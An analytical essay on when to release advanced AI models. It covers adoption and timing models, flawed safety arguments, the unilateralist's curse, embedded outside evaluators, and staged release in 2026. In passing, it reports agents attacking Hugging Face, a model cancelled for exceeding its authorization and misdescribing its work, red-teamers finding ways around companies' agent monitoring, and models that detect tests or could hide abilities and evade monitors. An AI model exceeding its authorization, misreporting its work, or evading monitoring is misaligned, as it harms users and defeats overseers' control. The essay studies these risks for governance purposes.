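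A sector should switch once this year's gain in output exceeds *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *D*. Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and *D* is the discounted loss if it could not. As long as no disaster happens, *μ* falls, so the planner lets sectors with larger potential damage switch too.

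In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start *μ* at 20% and set *λ* at 5% and *η* at one half, with damages between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly when a disaster would do large damage. One reason is that faster growth makes the disaster more damaging if it comes. Another is that most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little by comparison. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

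These decades are not a sensible timetable for AI. Both technologies start out equally productive in the example, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. The planner also learns only from the absence of a disaster, which is slow. With these numbers, 20 years without one reduce *μ* only from 20% to about 8%. If a laboratory could find the danger in two months, the wait would be far shorter. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, because people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first, but that it might also increase the risk.

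Their conclusion about private companies depends less on the exact numbers. A company that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt the technology earlier than the planner would. Taxes that differ by sector could correct this. If such taxes aren't possible, a regulator can still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen enough, while leaving the other sectors free to choose.

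Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that an extra unit of output is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones models a planner who can use AI to raise growth, but each year of use carries the same small risk of human extinction. How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as society gets richer.

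If people value consumption logarithmically, each doubling of income is worth as much as the previous one, and enough growth could compensate for a considerable risk. With a higher but still common degree of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. All future doublings together are then worth only twice the first, so it makes little sense to risk everybody's life for them. The planner becomes far more willing to take the risk if AI also lowers mortality, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does.

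### The human cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field. His argument centres on the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His first calculation ignores timing and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, although that is rarely the actual choice. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore increases remaining life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If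 a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would fall to a third.

Bostrom then lets the risk decline as safety research progresses. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, and let *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives the longest average life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

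or zero if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. For an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait in years | Risk at launch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.0% |

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety, and if it reduces the risk very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom's rule is to launch early in both cases, which is uncomfortable when the reason is that safety research is failing. He recommends never launching only if the initial risk is extremely high and research makes no progress.

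The waits become much longer under other assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year, but success raises life expectancy only to 60, the best wait is 8 years instead of 3.2.

The best wait also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people already alive. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, weighs the launch risk against the background risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. On that approach, it is best to wait until another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by no more than that year's background risk. With an invented background risk of 0.1% a year, and a launch risk that again starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is about 17 years. Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

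In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive now want more than additional healthy years. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter complained that the choice of ethical framework largely determines the answer, as the jump from 3 years to 17 suggests. Others thought Bostrom had neglected other ways of extending life and outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude.

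Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this framework as the whole truth and that his earlier papers had mostly considered the long-term future. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. This seems a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but a less convincing one of the comparison with surgery, because a patient normally consents to an operation and does not risk anyone else's life.

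In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits the early stages, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios it would be best to reach the necessary capability sooner than planned. But Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, with the largest gains in the first weeks or months and further rapid gains for about a year. In his models, the best choice is therefore often to pause for months or a few years at that point, before full deployment. Amodei thought, for a similar reason, that a pause in 2023 would have come too early.

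In a further version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and the developer runs a new safety test each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. The tests usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they often expose a very dangerous system. The developer does better with a rule based on the test results than with a date fixed in advance, because it can launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

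The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is harder to apply to the release of an ordinary model. About 7 million people die in any six weeks, but a developer that delays a model by that long is responsible only for the deaths the model would have prevented, and today's models prevent few deaths directly. The delay could still lead to many deaths if it postponed every later medical advance by six weeks. The effect could be much smaller if other developers are close behind, or if clinical trials are what holds a cure back.

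Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Most people who decide on release dates are none of these, which is a reason to account for the harms of waiting explicitly, though not to exaggerate them.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a related problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

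In Arrow and Fisher's problem, waiting leaves the land as it is, but companies go on releasing models while a government waits for better evidence about AI. Government inaction therefore does not automatically have the option value of waiting. That value depends on which step would be harder to undo. A reporting duty that expires after a year is easy to undo, whereas published weights cannot be recalled.

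Some rules do lasting harm, however. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A legislature could later change the law, but it would not get back the inventions companies had given up in the meantime.

The speed of AI development makes the dilemma worse. Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control in a way that people had no clear way to reverse. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack fell well short of such a loss of control, so it did not refute the judgment. But a minister who read the assessment in June could not have known that agents would attack a company a month later.

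A government that puts off a decision should therefore use the time to gather evidence, for instance through the disclosure requirements that Anthropic supported when it thought it was too early for detailed rules. Some of this evidence can come only from deployment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. More models can now also tell when they are being tested.

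In the worked example, this would lower the share of dangerous models that the test catches. If the share fell from 80% to 50%, waiting would be worth 6.26, less than the 6.7 from releasing at once. But this comparison relies on the developer's 3% estimate, which probably came from similarly poor tests and so may be wrong. If the true figure is 5%, waiting for the same poor test is worth 5.1, full release 4.5, and an immediate limited release 5.3.

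## Humility about one's own risk judgments

A developer that estimates a 3% chance of danger bases that figure on an argument from test results and assumptions, and the argument may contain an error its staff have missed. Humility has an effect only if it changes the estimate or who else has a say in the decision.

### When the safety argument is flawed

Suppose a report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The report gives P(*X* | *A*), the probability of *X* given *A*, but the person deciding needs P(*X*):

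P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe from a new model is 1 in 10,000. It accepts a 1% chance that this argument has a serious flaw, and thinks the risk would be 5% in that case. The total risk is then 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000599, or about 6 in 10,000. More than four fifths of this comes from the possible flaw. Further work within the same argument would therefore achieve little, since even reducing the stated risk to one in a million would leave the total at about 5 in 10,000.

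Assuming a 1% chance that an argument is seriously flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though they know a life may depend on it. Nobody has comparable figures for arguments about AI models.

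The 5% is much harder to defend. If the risk under a flawed argument were 0.5%, the total would be 1.5 in 10,000, and if it were 20%, 21 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the largest acceptable risk. If the developer's limit is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a flaw is 1%, the risk under a flawed argument must be below 1%, even if the model poses no risk when the argument is sound. A developer that cannot justify such a low figure has not shown that it meets its limit.

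An argument can fail in its theory, its model of the particular case or its calculations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Physicists made a subtler mistake about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. They calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Their argument relied partly on the fact that planets and stars have survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument after the collider had been running for five years. Even if such disasters were common, any observers would live on a planet that had escaped them, so Earth's survival doesn't show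 that they are rare. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, at below one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula includes the probability of disaster given a flaw.

The same distinction applies to a review METR (2026) published in May. Anthropic had concluded in February that the risks from automated research were low. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. This criticism of the argument left open whether the risk was in fact low.

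A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, both fail with probability 1 in 10,000, and the chance of both being flawed adds only 5 in a million to the total risk. Physicists used three arguments to show that the Large Hadron Collider would not create a dangerous black hole, each covering the case in which the previous one failed. AI developers will find this harder. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability and also that its monitoring would catch any attempt to use it. But a model that can hide the ability from testers might also evade the monitoring. If there is a 0.5% chance that one cause defeats both arguments, the chance of both being flawed adds at least 250 in a million to the total risk.

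Some people object that this reasoning would also count against dropping a pencil, since no argument can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. A related worry is that anyone could block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, though these probabilities also come from arguments that may be flawed.

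### Five developers, one mistake

One developer's mistake matters more when several developers face the same decision. Suppose five companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and a single release is enough to cause the harm. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41%. This can happen even if none of them is reckless, because the most optimistic of the five in effect decides for everyone.

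*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when each agent acts on its own judgment, an initiative goes ahead too often, even if every agent cares only about the common good. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of this curse.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower, and a developer can make a similar correction. Suppose a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before any tests, and each of five developers judges correctly 90% of the time. One developer tests the model, judges it safe, and now puts the chance of danger at 2.7%.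 If it then learns that the other four have independently judged the model dangerous, it should raise its estimate to 99.5%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position become less willing to act alone. The agents could vote on the decision, discuss it before anyone acts, or defer to what most others believe. The table shows the effect of three rules if each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

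| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one developer may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well at both releasing safe models and blocking dangerous ones. If every developer has a veto, however, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group blocks safe models as often as it would release dangerous ones if any developer could release alone.

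These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic because developers use similar tests, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of releasing a dangerous model would be 10% under every rule. If half of each developer's errors came from a flaw in tests they all share, the chance that at least one releases the model would fall from 41% to about 28%, but the chance that a majority approves it would rise from 0.9% to about 5%. Shared errors therefore make the curse less severe but weaken the remedy even more. They also make the other developers' doubts weaker evidence of danger. If the four who judged the model dangerous had all relied on one test, the fifth should put the chance of danger at 20%, not 99.5%.

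Conformity can also block good acts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. zachfreitasgroff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform about as much as they should, without knowing why. If so, deliberately trying to conform would make them conform too much. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents are not inherently subject to the curse, because one that accounts for its own fallibility will already act more cautiously.

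These are good reasons not to apply the principle of conformity everywhere. OpenAI published its pretraining scores without waiting for its competitors to agree, and the public knows more as a result. But many of history's admired dissenters wrote books or ran experiments that others were free to ignore. The case for conformity is much stronger when one mistake could harm everyone and nobody could reverse it, as with releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

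### Outside checks on a company that profits

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants only the common good. An AI developer also wants revenue, and it earns more if it finds its model safe. If this incentive raised each developer's chance of wrongly approving release from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one of the five releasing the model would rise from 41% to 67%.

Risk judgments can be biased even when everyone is honest. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants, and warn that it can affect protesters who expect danger as well as advocates who expect safety. They suggest that a blue team try to assess the risk objectively while a red team tries to show the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work over several rounds.

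Outsiders have already done something similar at AI companies. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the companies' defences.

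Anthropic's own rules require less. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the version of February 2026 commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that an independent review of a report becomes compulsory only when two conditions hold:

1. The model is "highly capable", meaning that it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security or the balance of power.
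2. Anthropic considers the published report significantly redacted.

The reviewer must then assess whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. A separate outside party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Williams and Freund still worry that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The second condition also leaves a gap, because a badly argued report does not need a review if Anthropic publishes it in full.

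In practice Anthropic has invited more scrutiny, and METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first review, METR received an unredacted draft of a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions its own assessment would depend on, although it could not publish the answers at the time.

The most recent of the five is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document,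 Anthropic estimated the factor at just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The company also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it was less informative than "about two", and only a reader with access to both versions could have noticed.

Embedding evaluators in a company is meant to make this kind of access continuous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It said it would instead let outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions.

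*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly challenge without revealing the redacted material.

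Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigations | With Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| More information | Without approval, subject to redactions | None named |
| Close to an employee's | Without approval, subject to redactions | METR |

Anthropic did not offer METR the freedom to publish from the start, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking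 the right to approve whole reports. Whichever account is right, each developer still chooses its own evaluators.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors are backed by a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can report that a model is dangerous, but nothing in the published terms allows it to stop Anthropic from training or releasing the model, so its influence comes from what it can tell the public.

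That makes the redactions important. In its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, as saying that the assessment began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The assessment may therefore be a poor guide to what the six evaluators will be able to publish.

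Funding creates another conflict of interest. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. This arrangement fits poorly with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses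 adopt AI. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* see a parallel with conflicts of interest in accounting and think only state regulation would be adequate.

Even so, a capable reviewer with good access could make a large difference. In the earlier example, the stated risk was 1 in 10,000 and the possible flaw raised it to 6 in 10,000. If a reviewer who would catch 80% of serious flaws finds none, the total falls to about 2 in 10,000. If the reviewer sees only what the company selected, would catch just 20% of serious flaws, and finds none, the total falls to about 5 in 10,000.

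### Doubt in both directions

Outside experts make mistakes too, and many have underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

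Others have expected too much too soon. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group later found that measured progress in 2025 had run at roughly two thirds of the pace it predicted. But by November 2026 the scenario looked too slow. METR had found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, and thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged this to be several months ahead of the scenario.

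The finding also surprised METR. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These few forecasts cannot establish a general bias in either direction, but they do show that an outside reviewer may share a developer's mistaken expectations, which would make the review less independent than it appears.

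The doubt raised by such errors should change a release decision only if it moves the developer's average estimate of the danger enough to make another option better. Uncertainty about the next model does not by itself justify restraint, nor do premature alarms in the past justify ignoring new warnings. In the earlier release example, limited release was best only if the chance of danger was between about 4.2% and 43%. A developer that thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or 5% has an average estimate of 3%, so full release is still best. If it also sees a 10% chance that its tests missed something and that the true figure is 20%, its average rises to 4.7%, and it should limit the release.

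The same reasoning can favour less restraint. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 50% would hold the model back. If it then accepts a 30% chance that this estimate is mistaken and the true figure is 5%, the average falls to 36.5%, and limited release becomes the better choice. Allowing for error raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. Ord and colleagues likewise note that their formula raises the estimate in their cases only because they study risks that experts have called tiny.

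Doubt about dates is different, because a late safeguard does more harm than an early one. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build a safeguard against an ability it expects in twelve months at the old pace of progress. With the speed-up Greenblatt expected, the ability would arrive after nine to ten and a half months, as the safeguard is finished or shortly after. If progress has doubled, the ability would arrive after six months, leaving three months without protection. If progress slows to two thirds of the old pace, the safeguard would sit unused for nine months, which wastes some money but does little harm.

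This is a good reason to start building safeguards early, but it is a reason to slow model development only when that work cannot start early, for example because researchers need the new model to find out how it fails. In that case, a faster pace leaves them less time.

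## Staged release

A developer that is unsure of its own estimate of a model's danger can release the model in stages, instead of releasing it to everyone at once or shelving it. At each stage, the developer uses what it has observed to decide whether to widen access. It may then discover a mistake while only a few people can be harmed. This works only if the developer learns something at each stage and can still withdraw access.

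### From internal use to open weights

| Step | Who bears the risk | What the developer can learn | Can it undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, the company's systems, and outsiders whom an agent reaches by accident | How the model behaves in long, real work | It can stop the model, but the code and research the model produced remain |
| Selected testers | The testers, and others if access leaks | Whether experts can get dangerous help from the model | Almost entirely |
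| Vetted customers | The customers and the people they serve | How the model performs in other organisations' systems | Mostly, by ending their access |
| Restricted public version | Everyone, but from fewer of the model's abilities | Ordinary uses, and new ways around the filters | In part |
| General access | Everyone | Rare harms and effects on society | In part |
| Open weights | Everyone, including from versions without refusals | Only what users choose to report | No |

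The developer can limit who uses the model, what the model will do for them, or both. Vetted customers may get a version that rarely refuses, while the public gets one that turns down the riskiest requests. Developers restrict the public version largely with misuse classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Anyone who gets past the classifiers can use the full model, so this step is safer than general access only while the classifiers work.

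Closing an account stops further use, but an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop people from using the model. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights the company planned to publish. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, he did so because OpenAI would have no way to take the model back. Before publishing it in August as gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already offered through its servers. This is a sensible test before an irreversible step because it examines what other people could turn the model into, though it can't cover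 retraining methods invented later.

### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write a few paragraphs of passable prose. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI could not take back a version once it was published, but releasing the weaker versions first let it watch what people did with them before it published the full model.

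*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes what OpenAI had learned. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's texts a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

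We can't tell from that result whether the delay prevented any misuse or whether there was little to prevent. Two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so for its last few months the restriction protected less than it seemed to. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was reasonable because OpenAI did not know what it had.

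Irene Solaiman, who had led the work on OpenAI's report, later placed these choices on a longer scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale starts with fully closed systems, moves through gradual release, use on the developer's website, access for other companies' software and downloadable weights, and ends with full openness, where the developer also publishes its data and code. No point on the scale is best for every model. More open release lets more outsiders study a system and find its faults, but gives the developer less control over misuse.

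### What developers held back in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not yet offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?*, the company said it had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports roughly 50 members, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

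According to Amodei, the restriction began before the public knew about it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

*What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because it knew what the model could do with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 because it did not. A developer should use the time differently in each case. OpenAI needed to find out whether GPT-2 was dangerous at all, while Anthropic needed its partners to repair software and its own staff to build better filters.

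Not everyone accepted Anthropic's explanation. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision. Such a shortage explains why Anthropic served few customers, but not why it chose the makers of widely used software and offered to cover the first $100 million of their costs. The article also cites Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate for its cyber tests or compared the model with standard tools for finding flaws. Her objection is fair, since without that rate outsiders can't tell how often the model reports flaws that aren't there.

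In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers in a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities, which OpenAI had rated critical. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

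In between, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited nearly two months for GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI still released another model in the family, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists among that week's new releases.

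Vetting customers would have done little about this fault, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly can harm an honest and careful customer as much as anyone. Limiting a model to trusted users reduces the risk of misuse but not the risk that the model will misbehave on its own, so cancelling the release was probably the better choice.

Google's restriction on Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. On 30 September the company opened the model to cyber defenders through its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations, admits only approved teams, and forbids them to resell or share their access. In Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Google product lead Tulsee Doshi justified the limited start by saying it gave Google more confidence in the model and got a strong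 defensive tool to defenders as soon as possible.

The restriction ended on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

Two weeks is a short head start for defenders. Google's own security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The short period is easier to justify if Google's misuse filters worked well, or if attackers could already get similar help from other models.

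In the latest case, Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause was still in effect at the start of December. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this passage but links it to a six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Scripps News reports that the six-week delay applies to the start of training for Anthropic's next model, while the pause in releases has no fixed length.

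### Who decides that a stage is over

Developers gave a reason for each restriction but were vague about what would end it. According to Schenck's summary, Google would widen access to Argon once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. Thezvi wrote that wider access to Mythos was to depend on how Project Glasswing went, and asked who would decide. Anthropic's condition in November is more specific because it names the safeguard that has to improve, but an outsider who doesn't know the required standard can't tell whether the classifiers have met it.

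A condition for wider release that others could check would name a measurement, a required result and someone to confirm it. For instance, a developer might promise to open a model to the public once 20 outside experts have each spent 40 hours trying and failing to get a working attack past the classifiers. The developer should also say what would make it return to an earlier stage.

One reason to leave some room for judgment is that a developer that publishes its exact test may end up training its filters to pass it. Another is that a new kind of attack can make the test obsolete before the stage ends. Both problems seem manageable if the developer can add requirements as it learns more but has to explain publicly why it drops one.

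The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delays. It mainly criticizes the postponed training run, for which Anthropic supplied both the original date and the new one. The pause in releases is also hard to verify, because Anthropic has not told the public which launches it moved. The blog also notes that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The pause may apply only to later or stronger models, so these releases don't contradict it, but they make it hard to judge how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing. METR's embedded evaluators could check the dates and the classifier results if Anthropic gave them the records.

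### What a small group can reveal

A small first group will usually find a model's common faults but miss the rare ones. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, for example by encouraging a delusion, there is only a 1% chance that the harm will appear among the first 1,000 users. The chance rises to about 10% with 10,000 users and 63% with 100,000.

Expanding gradually still helps a great deal. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 users, then 10,000, then 100,000 and so on until it reaches 100 million, and stops after the first stage in which it sees the harm. On average, about four people suffer the harm, compared with about 1,000 if the developer releases the model to all 100 million at once. If the developer notices only one case in ten, the average under gradual expansion rises to about 43.

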